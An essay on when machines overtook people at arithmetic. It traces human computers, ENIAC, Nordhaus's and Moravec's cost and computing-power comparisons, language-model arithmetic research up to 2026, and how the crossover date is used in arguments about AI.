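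The first stage is the weakest. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, called calculating "labour harder than thrashing" in the seventeenth century, long before anyone divided the work up. In nineteenth-century Massachusetts, the philosopher Chauncey Wright did a whole year's computing for the American almanac in two or three months, working late into the night with cigars to keep him going, which suggests he wanted to get it out of the way. People probably admired the ability to calculate but disliked doing it, and both attitudes are much older than de Prony.

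The 1946 headlines comparing a machine with Einstein are harder to reconcile with the idea that machines did not gain in standing by calculating. One possible explanation is that ENIAC did more than calculate. Daston's evidence comes from machines that a person had to work with keys, cranks or cards, whereas ENIAC ran through an entire problem unattended. *The Times* mentioned its memory, and Mountbatten talked about choice and judgement, which neither would have attributed to an adding machine.

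But many of the headlines were about speed, and Einstein was not famous for fast arithmetic. The editors seem to have treated mathematics and calculation as the same thing. The War Department, however, called calculating "drudgery", and Mauchly took the same view. Daston's account therefore fits the people who employed human computers or built machines to replace them, but not newspaper readers, many of whom still took fast calculation for intelligence. Martin cites American surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of people still thought of computers as "awesome thinking machines".

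The other half of Daston's claim is better supported, because the newspapers raised the standing of the machine but not of human computers. The *Philadelphia Record* reported that the machine "Does Work of 20,000 Persons", though the Army had only ever employed about 200 human computers.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Weber (2021) noted in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* that the phrase had its own Wikipedia page. He quotes the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks, who complained that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, people say "Oh, that's just a computation".

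The American computer scientist Larry Tesler came up with the best-known version around 1970. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later said that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's wording fits a research field whose problems stop counting as AI once they are solved. Weber's example is software that reads printed text, which was a classic AI problem until somebody solved it and it became an ordinary utility. Tesler's wording is about what people are willing to call intelligent, and it can be understood in two ways.

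On one reading, people change the test for intelligence because they don't want machines to pass it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, proposed in 1955 that a machine's behaviour should count as intelligent if we would call it intelligent in a person. Employers treated calculating as work for intelligent people. Britain's almanac office chose its machine operators by an examination in English, arithmetic, general knowledge and mathematics, and the University of Pennsylvania hired college graduates to calculate trajectories. It seems unfair to require a degree for a job and then decide, once a machine can do it, that the job never took any intelligence.

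Some writing from the 1940s supports this reading. In July 1949 a columnist in The Spectator credited EDSAC, a new computer at Cambridge, with a memory and "miraculous powers of combination and deduction", and said that it reached conclusions beyond human capacity. In the same sentence, the columnist called it "unable to think", because mathematicians first had to put each question into simple terms. But a few years earlier, hardly anyone would have said that a person could deduce things without thinking.

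Chess lost its standing as a test of thinking before machines could play it well. Turing had used it for years as his main example of machine intelligence, and he was still doing so at a seminar in Manchester in October 1949, according to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi thought a machine could play chess because somebody could specify the rules. Gonçalves argues that this persuaded Turing to base his test on conversation instead. The surviving notes of the seminar don't record such an exchange, and Turing still recommended trying chess as well as language at the end of the paper that proposed the test. Whether or not it persuaded Turing, Polanyi's argument would exclude in advance any ability that somebody managed to program from counting as thinking.

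On the other reading, people learned that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought. For arithmetic, the order of events favours this reading. De Prony and Condorcet were calling calculation mechanical in the 1790s, about 150 years before ENIAC. No machine was competing with people at calculation then, so they can't have been defending human pride. They had seen people who knew only how to add and subtract produce tables of logarithms, which is evidence about how much intelligence the task requires.

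We can also infer more from a person's skill at calculating than from a machine's. Someone who can work out a trajectory by hand can usually read instructions, explain the method to a colleague and see when an answer is absurd. Employers could therefore use arithmetic as a sign of general ability, even if the arithmetic itself required little of it. A machine's arithmetic is no sign of these other abilities. On the night before its demonstration, ENIAC kept calculating a shell's trajectory below ground level, an error that any of the human computers would have noticed.

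Weber argues that the founders of AI were wrong about which abilities needed the most intelligence. Logic and mathematics had long ranked among the highest achievements of the human mind, yet simple electronic switches were enough for large parts of both. The founders expected seeing and walking, which animals can do, to follow soon afterwards, but these proved much harder. They could hardly have discovered their mistake without building the machines.

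For arithmetic, the evidence favours the second reading. ENIAC showed that correct sums don't require understanding, but Dunkin and the women at Aberdeen may still have used it when they calculated, because very different processes can produce the same number. In *OK computer*, Schaffer suggests that ideas about what is properly human and what is merely mechanical "develop in tandem". If so, the meaning of "thinking" was also shifting, and some of the change was neither a discovery nor a trick.

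For other abilities, one way to avoid changing the standard after a machine meets it is to name the standard in advance. The British statistician I. J. Good (1951) did this in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*. He thought that a machine would probably cross the line between man's intellectual inferior and superior when it "could do its own programming". De Prony's middle tier had done work much like programming for the people below them.

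## People and machines on one scale of speed and cost

Nobody has a unit for thinking, but additions are easy to count. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, put 253 computing devices on a single scale that starts from a person with pencil and paper. By his main table, computing power grew about 2 trillion times between 1850 and 2006. The price of a calculation fell by a factor of 7 trillion after inflation, and by 73 trillion relative to wages. (In his abstract the range is 1.7 to 76 trillion.)

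Nearly all of this growth came after 1945. Machines overtook human computers somewhere in the first tenfold or hundredfold increase, where Nordhaus had the poorest data.

### The pencil-and-paper unit

In Nordhaus's index, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 has a computing power of 1. He rated many early machines by how fast they added, but for electronic machines he needed measures that included multiplication. One of these, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, assumes seven additions for every multiplication. By that measure, the person's average time for an operation is (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or about 16 seconds. ENIAC's is half a millisecond, so it is 32,000 times as fast. Machines also score higher on Moravec's formula if they handle longer numbers or have more memory.

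Additions per second are a poor measure of a modern computer's power, so for recent machines Nordhaus used standard sets of test programs. One set, from 2000, includes chess, word processing and a weather model. To compare old machines with new ones, he chained the different measures together. If machine B adds 100 times as fast as machine A, and machine C runs the test programs 50 times as fast as B, then C counts as 5,000 times as powerful as A, even though A could never run them.

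An error at any link of such a chain carries over to every later machine. As a check, the economist Ray Fair timed a Dell personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, while the chained index gave 410 billion. The two figures are close, given how large a range the index covers.

Before 1945 the price of computing fell by 0.6 per cent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Over the next ten years it fell by about 36 per cent a year (Nordhaus gives 45, on a logarithmic scale). Nordhaus's test for a break in the trend gave 1944, but could not distinguish it from the surrounding years.

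### A clerk, a desk calculator and ENIAC

Nordhaus listed his figures for individual machines in an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002). The row for a clerk goes back to a book the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published in 1909, which shows a column of about 36 sums of money. An "eight dollar a week clerk" listed and added them in nine minutes, or 15 seconds each. With a Burroughs machine, the same clerk needed a minute and a half. Nordhaus entered the clerk at 0.07 additions a second, almost exactly the book's rate for the clerk without the machine.

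He calculated each machine's hourly cost by taking about 20 per cent of its price a year for interest and depreciation, dividing that by 2,000 working hours, and adding the operators' pay. For ENIAC, 20 per cent of $487,000 is $97,400 a year, or $49 an hour, and the operators' pay brings the total to $51. In 1996 dollars, ENIAC cost $346 an hour and the clerk $2.17. ENIAC was 160 times as expensive as the clerk but 40,000 times as fast, so each of its operations cost about 1/250 as much.

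In the table, the last column converts Nordhaus's costs into the price of the arithmetic that the clerk did by hand in an hour.

| Method and date | Additions a second | Multiplications a second | Power (by hand = 1) | Price of an hour's hand arithmetic, 1996 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 1890 | 0.07 | | 1 | 2.17 |
| Marchant desk calculator, 1935 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.23 |
| Bell Labs Model I, 1939 | 10 | 0.02 | 10 | 2.54 |
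| Harvard Mark I, 1944 | 3.3 | 0.17 | 89 | 2.01 |
| ENIAC, 1946 | 5,000 | 385 | 40,000 | 0.009 |

The Marchant's saving over hand calculation looks small because Nordhaus priced the hand clerk's labour at 1890 wages and the Marchant operator's at 1935 wages, which were more than twice as high after inflation. At equal wages, the Marchant would cut the cost of an operation by a factor of 4.3 instead of 1.8.

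In the Tokyo match of 1946, Private Wood took 2.4 seconds for each number he added on his electric calculator. In 1909, the Burroughs clerk had taken 2.5 seconds. Both speeds depended on how fast a person could press keys, which helps to explain why Nordhaus found so little progress before the war.

### Two crossover dates

To date the crossover from the table, we compare a person using a Marchant with American machines that could carry out several steps without a person in between. The Bell Labs Model I, which telephone engineers used for complex numbers, had 2.2 times the Marchant's power, but each operation cost twice as much. Five years later, an operation on the Mark I still cost 60 per cent more than on a Marchant. ENIAC was the first of these machines in regular use to be cheaper per operation, by a factor of about 140. Machines therefore overtook the person with a Marchant in speed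 in 1939 and in cost in 1946.

Including Konrad Zuse's machines in Berlin would make the dates earlier, 1938 for speed and 1941 for cost. But the draft's price for the first machine is the cost of rebuilding it in 1989, and the price for the 1941 Z3 leaves out Zuse's own labour.

The date for speed is uncertain because Nordhaus rated the Marchant by its additions alone and the Model I by Moravec's formula. The Model I added 33 times as fast as the Marchant but took 50 seconds to multiply, while the Marchant took 10. If we apply Moravec's formula to both, the Model I is slower than the Marchant, and the first American machine to overtake the Marchant is the Bell Labs Model II of 1942. The gap between the two dates then shrinks to four years.

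A third date, around 1950, follows from the number of machines in use. Nordhaus estimates that in 1900 the machines in the United States could do about a thousandth of the arithmetic that the country's entire workforce could have done by hand if it had spent all its working hours calculating. By the middle of the century, the machines could do roughly as much as the workforce could have.

### How good the early figures are

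The figure for the clerk's speed comes partly from a company that sold adding machines and had good reason to choose a slow clerk. Nordhaus checked the figures with his own trials and revised his estimate. His draft gives the clerk about 14 seconds for an addition in the appendix and 10 in the text, and by 2007 he had lowered the figure to 7. Going from 14 seconds to 7 doubles the clerk's speed, which halves every machine's advantage.

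Nordhaus answers such doubts by arguing that progress has been so fast that errors of 10 or 20 per cent hardly matter, and that economics in this area is "a one-digit science". That argument holds for a gain of 2 trillion, which would still be enormous at 1 trillion, but not for a crossover date, because the Model I's entire lead over the Marchant is a factor of 2.2. Nordhaus also warns that estimates for early machines vary by as much as a factor of three, and considers only 12 of the 32 pre-1940 technologies reasonably well documented.

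The assumption of 2,000 hours a year matters most for machines that stood idle. By the draft's figures, the Scheutz difference engine did arithmetic at seven times the clerk's speed and 40 per cent of the cost, but Farr's office soon gave up its own engine. Nordhaus counted only about 8 cents an hour for labour, in 1996 dollars, although these machines needed constant attention. If we add a full-time attendant at the clerk's wage, the engine must run some 950 hours a year to become cheaper than the clerk. The only work we know the Scheutz engine did in Albany is two sets of tables.

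ENIAC's cost advantage is much more certain. In December 1947 it did two hours of productive work a week, or about 100 hours a year. Spreading its whole annual cost over those hours makes each operation 18 times as expensive, but that is still just over an eighth of the cost on a Marchant. The labour charge of about $2 an hour is certainly too low, since six junior computers at Langley's rate of $1,440 a year would have cost more than $4 an hour. Correcting it would barely change the result, because the machine cost much more than its staff.

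Prices are uncertain too. Nordhaus used $200,000 for the Mark I, but GSI's *cpu performance*, a table on the website of a German research centre, lists it at $442,686. At that price, an operation on the Mark I cost almost twice as much as one by hand. For the years from 1945 to 1966, Nordhaus relied partly on studies by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. A blog post, The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), criticises Knight for never explaining how he obtained his costs. Many customers rented their computers, and manufacturers' quoted prices may have differed from what customers paid. Nordhaus could not find Knight's underlying data.

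The index also leaves out programming, since Nordhaus includes neither the cost nor the benefit of software and similar aids. He writes that this hardly matters for adding machines, where the main extra was a roll of paper. It matters a great deal for ENIAC, because his figures exclude the time people spent on setup and checking.

### The curves of Moravec and Kurzweil

Before Nordhaus, Moravec (1998) drew a similar curve in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, showing how many million instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 bought in each year from 1900. He estimated that by 1940 machines calculated a thousand times faster than people did by hand. Nordhaus, who started from Moravec's data, found "perhaps a factor of 10" between a skilled clerk and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s.

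Some of the difference probably comes from the data. Nordhaus complained that Moravec's figures had little documentation and that some were wrong, so he began checking them. He kept Moravec's ratings unchanged for a few early machines, including a 1911 Monroe desk calculator rated 40 per cent slower than a person with a pencil. That is hard to believe, because the Burroughs clerk worked six times as fast with a machine as without one. Ratings that were too low for early machines would make the growth that followed look too fast.

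Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, charted calculations per second per $1,000 over the same century. The source note for his chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, lists several chronologies of computing from the web, a magazine article and the Army's monograph on its computers. The chronologies are useful for dates, but they were not compiled to compare speeds or prices.

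AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several of these series. Since the 1940s, the computing a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years, and the series measured in instructions per second agree well on this. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two of the four series it examines start from Moravec's data. The series conflict for the years before 1940. One based on Moravec shows a gain of about 250 times in 48 years, while an early version of Nordhaus's paper shows a slight decline.

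AI Impacts also noticed that Nordhaus's prices seemed to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude, and repeated the warning with its copy of his figures, *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*. The discrepancy probably arises because Moravec divided a machine's speed by the price of the whole machine, whereas Nordhaus used the cost of running it for one second. If a machine costs 20 per cent of its purchase price a year and runs for 7.2 million seconds in that year, each second costs one 36-millionth of the purchase price, or between seven and eight orders of magnitude less.

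Moravec's kind of curve shows how much computing power a $1,000 machine provides, so a person has no natural place on it. Including one requires an hourly wage, as in Nordhaus's index, or some other way of expressing a person as a piece of hardware.

### From a clerk to a brain

Moravec chose the second option and estimated how large a computer would have to be to match the brain. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The argument runs as follows:

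1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A computer program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to do the retina's work.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The third step depends on measuring size by volume. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the volume-based estimate.

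Moravec supported the higher figure with chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But this fraction is a guess that happens to make the two numbers agree. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it may have needed far more computing than Kasparov did to play equally well.

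In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared this estimate with others. Moravec's total is only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, too few to simulate a neuron in detail. It is enough only if a programmer can replace groups of about a thousand neurons with something simpler that does the same job. Bostrom found this plausible in the end. But he argued that unless people can build such groups without first building a whole brain, they will save this computing power only after they already have a machine equal to a human.

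In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) wrote that Moravec's article had made him consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive. He thought its major flaw was that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections.

### A minute for one multiplication

On Nordhaus's scale, a person takes 80 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers, which involves 25 single-digit products. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16, so it should take about 50 seconds. If Moravec's estimate is right, the brain does the equivalent of 5 quadrillion computer instructions in that time, while the person completes perhaps 40 small steps, such as "seven eights are 56, write 6, carry 5".

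The two figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Moravec rated a brain by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate everything the brain does. Most of what a brain does is seeing, moving and other activities for which nerve cells have special connections, and nobody can switch those cells to arithmetic. Someone doing a sum on paper uses an enormous amount of processing to recognise the digits and guide the pencil, but works through the sum itself consciously, one step at a time.

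Machines built for one purpose have the same limitation. Moravec rates Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 for general use, because its special chips could only process chess moves. He rates a person at less than a millionth of a MIPS for general calculation. By his figures, the brain is at least 100 trillion times as powerful at its ordinary work as at calculation.

"Human level" can therefore mean two very different speeds. ENIAC equalled 40,000 people on Nordhaus's scale, but less than a ten-billionth of one person on Moravec's. The scales also differ in how they compare people with each other. Wim Klein calculated several times as fast as a physicist with a desk calculator, but a rating based on brain volume would rate the two men equally.

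The dates when machines overtook Nordhaus's clerk and Moravec's estimate of the brain are just as far apart. The desk machines of the late nineteenth century were already faster than the clerk. Nordhaus equates 1 MIPS with about 150 million people calculating by hand, so Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power equals 15 quadrillion people. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the largest supercomputer of November 2006, had about nine times that power.

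Comparing costs gives another date. Moravec argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and in 1998 he expected that to happen in the 2020s. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* objects that this price is far too low. A $1,000 brain that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, and an employer would gladly pay hundreds of times more. Grace (2015), who worked on the same project, used 2015 prices to calculate that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had been cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour since about 2009.

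Grace reasoned that if Moravec's estimate was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have started. It had not, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong. In 2009 Moravec lengthened his forecast to another 20 or 30 years, apparently because he thought prices had been falling more slowly since 1990. AI Impacts knew of no such slowdown at the time, but it later found that from 2011 to 2017 the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper, up from about four.

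## Language models and arithmetic, 2020 to 2026

By Moravec's estimate, the largest supercomputer of 2006 already had more computing power than a human brain. Yet in 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 got about three-quarters of four-digit additions wrong. The hardware was not the cause, since it did roughly 175 billion multiplications for every few characters GPT-3 wrote, one for each of the model's adjustable numbers. ENIAC would have needed more than 15 years to do that many.

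GPT-3 is a language model, trained on a vast amount of text by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it got better at predicting the next piece of text. It answers a sum the same way, by predicting the text that should follow the question. The chips it runs on have circuits for adding, but these work on the model's internal numbers and do not directly receive the two numbers in the question. Any method the model has for adding those two numbers must therefore come from its training.

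### One sum in pieces

To add 58,347 and 41,653 on paper, a person starts with the units, where 7 + 3 makes 10, and carries a one. Every other column adds up to 9, so the carry runs all the way to the left and the answer is 100,000. If the second number ended in 2, the answer would be 99,999. A language model normally writes from left to right, so it has to choose the first digit of the answer before it writes anything else, even though that digit depends here on the last digits of the two numbers.

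Some language models read numbers in groups of digits rather than one digit at a time. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-rithmetic* that OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, leaving any remaining digits in a shorter group at the end.

| Number | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| 58347 | 583 | 47 |
| 41653 | 416 | 53 |
| 100000, the correct answer | 100 | 000 |
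| 99999, the answer if the second number ended in 2 | 999 | 99 |

When 58347 + 41653 is split into pieces from the left, the 583 and the 416 count hundreds, but the 100 at the start of the answer counts thousands. The first pieces add up to 999, but the answer doesn't begin with 999 because 47 + 53 produces a carry. Writing the numbers with commas, as 58,347 and 41,653, would split them from the right, so that the pieces lined up. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that grouping digits from the right made OpenAI's GPT-4 more accurate.

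### The early scores

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each type, with some solved examples before each question. The model got every two-digit addition right, 80 per cent of the three-digit ones, 26 per cent of the four-digit ones and 9 or 10 per cent of the five-digit ones. It also got 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications right. Without the solved examples, its score on four-digit addition fell to 4 per cent.

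The researchers searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17 of them, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Many of its wrong answers lacked a carried one, which suggests that it was calculating.

Three years later, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested newer models on multiplication. ChatGPT got 55 per cent of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59 per cent, and scores fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew longer. The researchers also gave GPT-3 extra training on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had been trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

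Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen before, and suggested that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, might be inherently limited at such tasks. Their results fit the first claim well, but the second now looks doubtful, at least for multiplications of the sizes they tested.

### How models add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined the internals of three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. If one full turn takes ten steps, a number's height on the helix gives its rough size, and its position around the turn gives its last digit. To add 4 to 7, the model rotates the 7 by four steps, past 0 to 1, which is the last digit of 11.

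Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Modular Arithmetic* that models process units, tens and hundreds along different internal paths, even when they read a three-digit number as a single piece. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers reported something like a memorised addition table in one of the company's models. According to a review of the paper, one part of the network responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours an answer ending in 5.

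These findings are compatible. A model that combines a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit will get most short sums right. It will be least accurate in the middle digits of long sums, where a carry determines which of two consecutive values is correct.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, and the models got between 25 and 61 per cent right. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, its answer was off by about 1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 93 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent by chance. This would make sense if the model represented whether a digit was odd or even separately from its exact value. But the two models from other companies showed no such pattern, so it may be peculiar to the Qwen family.

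### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication needs more information for each digit. To multiply 12 by 34 column by column, start with the units, 2 × 4 = 8. The tens are 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds are 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4, and the answer is 408. In general, if *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on are the digits of one number from the right, and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on those of the other, the total for column *k* is

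*c*ₖ = (the sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from column *k* − 1.

For two four-digit numbers, the units digit depends on one single-digit product, but the fourth digit from the right depends on ten.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer on 80,800 examples of this size. It got about 81 per cent of the digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole answers. It soon learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. A network with twelve layers instead of two did no better. Both networks wrote the units first, so writing from left to right can't explain the failure.

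The researchers found two ways to fix this. The first was to include the written working in the training examples, then remove a little more of it in each round until only the question and the answer were left. The network trained this way got every test problem right. The second was to train the network to predict the running total *c*ₖ as well as the digit, which raised its accuracy to 99 per cent. The small network was therefore capable of multiplying, but ordinary training had got stuck before it reached a solution.

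Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, instead attributes the difficulty to how the problem is laid out. When a multiplication is written on one line, digits that must be combined are far apart. Wei arranged the single-digit products in a grid, in binary, so that each step involved only neighbouring squares. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits.

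The result is striking, but Wei had done much of the work beforehand. The grid already contained all the single-digit products, and the training examples showed the correct next state of the grid at each step. The network had to learn only how to shift and carry, so its role was like that of de Prony's bottom tier. Several other types of network, including transformers, failed with the same grid, so the layout alone isn't enough.

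Writing out the working also helps only if each step is small. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a tiny model splits 983 × 43 into six simpler products and gets them all right. It then has to add the six products in one step, and writes 43,992 instead of 42,269.

### What the models of 2026 can do

The strongest models do far better, but how much better depends on what they are allowed to use. Some can now multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly when they have to answer at once, with no written working. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, a paper mainly about monitoring AI systems, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) set 13 models 1,000 such problems. GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent right, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 96 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 66 per cent and the older GPT-5.2 33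 per cent. The researchers warn against treating the figures as a ranking, but the gap between the two GPT models is too wide to dismiss easily.

The models of 2025 did worse on long additions. Bie and colleagues at Google asked for sums of numbers with up to 100 digits and told the models to write just the answer. They don't report whether the models could reason privately first, so the test may not be unaided. Most models made noticeable errors by 20 digits. Most of the errors came from misaligning the numbers or from mishandling a carry where a column adds up to 9 or 10. About a fifth of columns do. If a model gets each of these columns wrong with probability *p*, its chance of getting the whole sum right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of such columns. At *p* = 2 per cent, a 75-digit sum with 15 such columns is right 74 per cent of the time.

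Writing out the steps removes most of these errors. On 31 October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gave several models 220 problems and let them reason at length before answering. The three strongest performed as follows.

| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits | Products of 2 to 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
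| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 120 of 120 |

Gemini reached its length limit on eight of the longest sums. The wrong answers from GPT and Claude looked just like right ones. Mohsenvand ran each problem once, so differences of a few points mean little. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November.

Language models make different kinds of arithmetic errors when they can use a calculator or run code. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, while letting it run programs. It usually wrote a short script to do the sum and was far more accurate than without one. Its remaining errors came from failing to use the tool or from miscopying the result. According to Bolton and colleagues, commercial models now often hand larger calculations to such tools. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*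 (2026), a survey, finds that this use of tools has overshadowed research into how models do arithmetic unaided.

Mohsenvand's own system divides the work between a small language model and an ordinary program. The model does long arithmetic on a sheet of squares, seeing only three squares at a time and writing a digit, a carry and the next operation. The program moves it along the sheet. The rules for addition cover 242 cases, the 200 in the table for Turing's human computer plus those with blank squares, and the rules for all operations cover 2,446. Mohsenvand checked every case and proved that this guarantees correct steps on numbers of any length, provided the ordinary program works correctly. He also proved that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee if each step may depend on all the earlier ones, as in normal written working. On a laptop, the system takes about 2 seconds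 for a sum of up to 20 digits, 10,000 times as long as ENIAC took to add two ten-digit numbers.

### Hardware, program and general system

"Machines overtook people at arithmetic" has a different date depending on what "machines" refers to.

| What is dated | Example | When it overtook people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Relay and electronic calculators | In speed between 1939 and 1942, in cost by 1946 |
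| One program | ENIAC set up for trajectories | In speed, with accuracy to match, by 1946 |
| A learned general system | Language models | In accuracy, probably between 2023 and 2026 |

Hardware is the circuits that do each operation. A program makes those circuits carry out one kind of calculation. Wei's network counts as a program, although it learned its rule from examples. A general system takes questions on any subject in ordinary words, and nobody designed it specifically for arithmetic.

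The range in the last row is wide because neither Baherwani and colleagues nor Mohsenvand tested any people. Someone multiplying two 20-digit numbers with pencil and paper would need 400 single-digit multiplications, which would take about 21 minutes at Nordhaus's rate of 80 seconds for two five-digit numbers. Few people would get 20 such products right in a row without checking. In 2023, a careful schoolchild with a pencil could probably have beaten GPT-4's 59 per cent accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers. For long products with written working, language models therefore overtook people no later than October 2026, some 80 years after ENIAC.

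Language models, like the differential analyser, were fast at arithmetic before they were accurate. GPT-3 could write a five-digit answer sooner than most people could work one out, but this was no use when nine in ten of its answers were wrong. In 2026, some models that helped mathematicians prove new results still made mistakes in long addition. The date when hardware overtook people at arithmetic was therefore a poor guide to when a general system running on that hardware would do so.

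### Who gets the calculator

Each of the three conditions has a natural human counterpart. A model that answers at once should be compared with a person doing mental arithmetic, and a model that writes out its working with a person using pencil and paper. In the first comparison, GPT-5.5 would beat almost anyone without Wim Klein's gift for mental calculation.

An employer choosing between a clerk and a model that can run code should let the clerk use a calculator, since every clerk already has one. Both then get their arithmetic from the same kind of machine, so the comparison is about how well each chooses the right calculation, enters the numbers and copies the result. Gemini's remaining errors were in these steps, as were many of those in Comrie's office.

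When a language model multiplies by running code, a correct answer is little evidence of what the network has learned, because a pocket calculator of the 1970s could already multiply without error. It is still reasonable to count the code as part of the machine when judging the product. The model and its code run on similar hardware and the company sells them together, whereas a person's calculator is a separate object.

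The network adds the ability to set up the calculation. Beck's physicist at CERN would have spent a month writing a program, whereas Gemini wrote its own scripts from a question in plain English. For a small calculation that somebody needs only once, this may reduce the total time more than any increase in operation speed since ENIAC. It also introduces a new source of error, because the network can set up the wrong calculation and exact arithmetic can't correct that. A version of Mohsenvand's model that turns word problems into calculations got about 7 per cent of them wrong.

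## How the date is used in arguments about AI

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from the fact that machines calculate better than they do. Some see arithmetic as the first of many abilities that machines have taken over, and expect them to take over all the rest. Others reply that machines have been better at sums for eighty years and nothing terrible has happened. Both conclusions depend on when machines overtook people, and an argument that works with only one date is weak, because several are defensible: about 1940 for Aberdeen's differential analyser, 1946 for ENIAC, and some time between 2023 and 2026 for language models.

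### Arithmetic first, then the rest

In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) wrote that "machines have been better than us at doing sums for decades" and asked whether they are now better at pure mathematical reasoning too. Ten days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with the company's model Claude. Pagel says such systems propose a strategy, split the problem into smaller claims and abandon dead ends, which she calls "certainly not just fancy arithmetic".

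By September 2026, OpenAI's models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) asks whether anyone can rule out that AI will one day outdo people at every kind of mental work, now that it solves problems on which mathematicians had failed for generations. He goes on to reject that inference.

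The inference needs two premises. The first is that machines overtake humans at one ability after another in some order, with each success bringing the next one closer. The second is that the remaining abilities differ only in degree from those at which machines have already overtaken humans.

Moravec gave the best-known picture of this in 1998, in the article that estimated the brain's computing power. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are the peaks. The flood had displaced human computers half a century earlier and was just reaching the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

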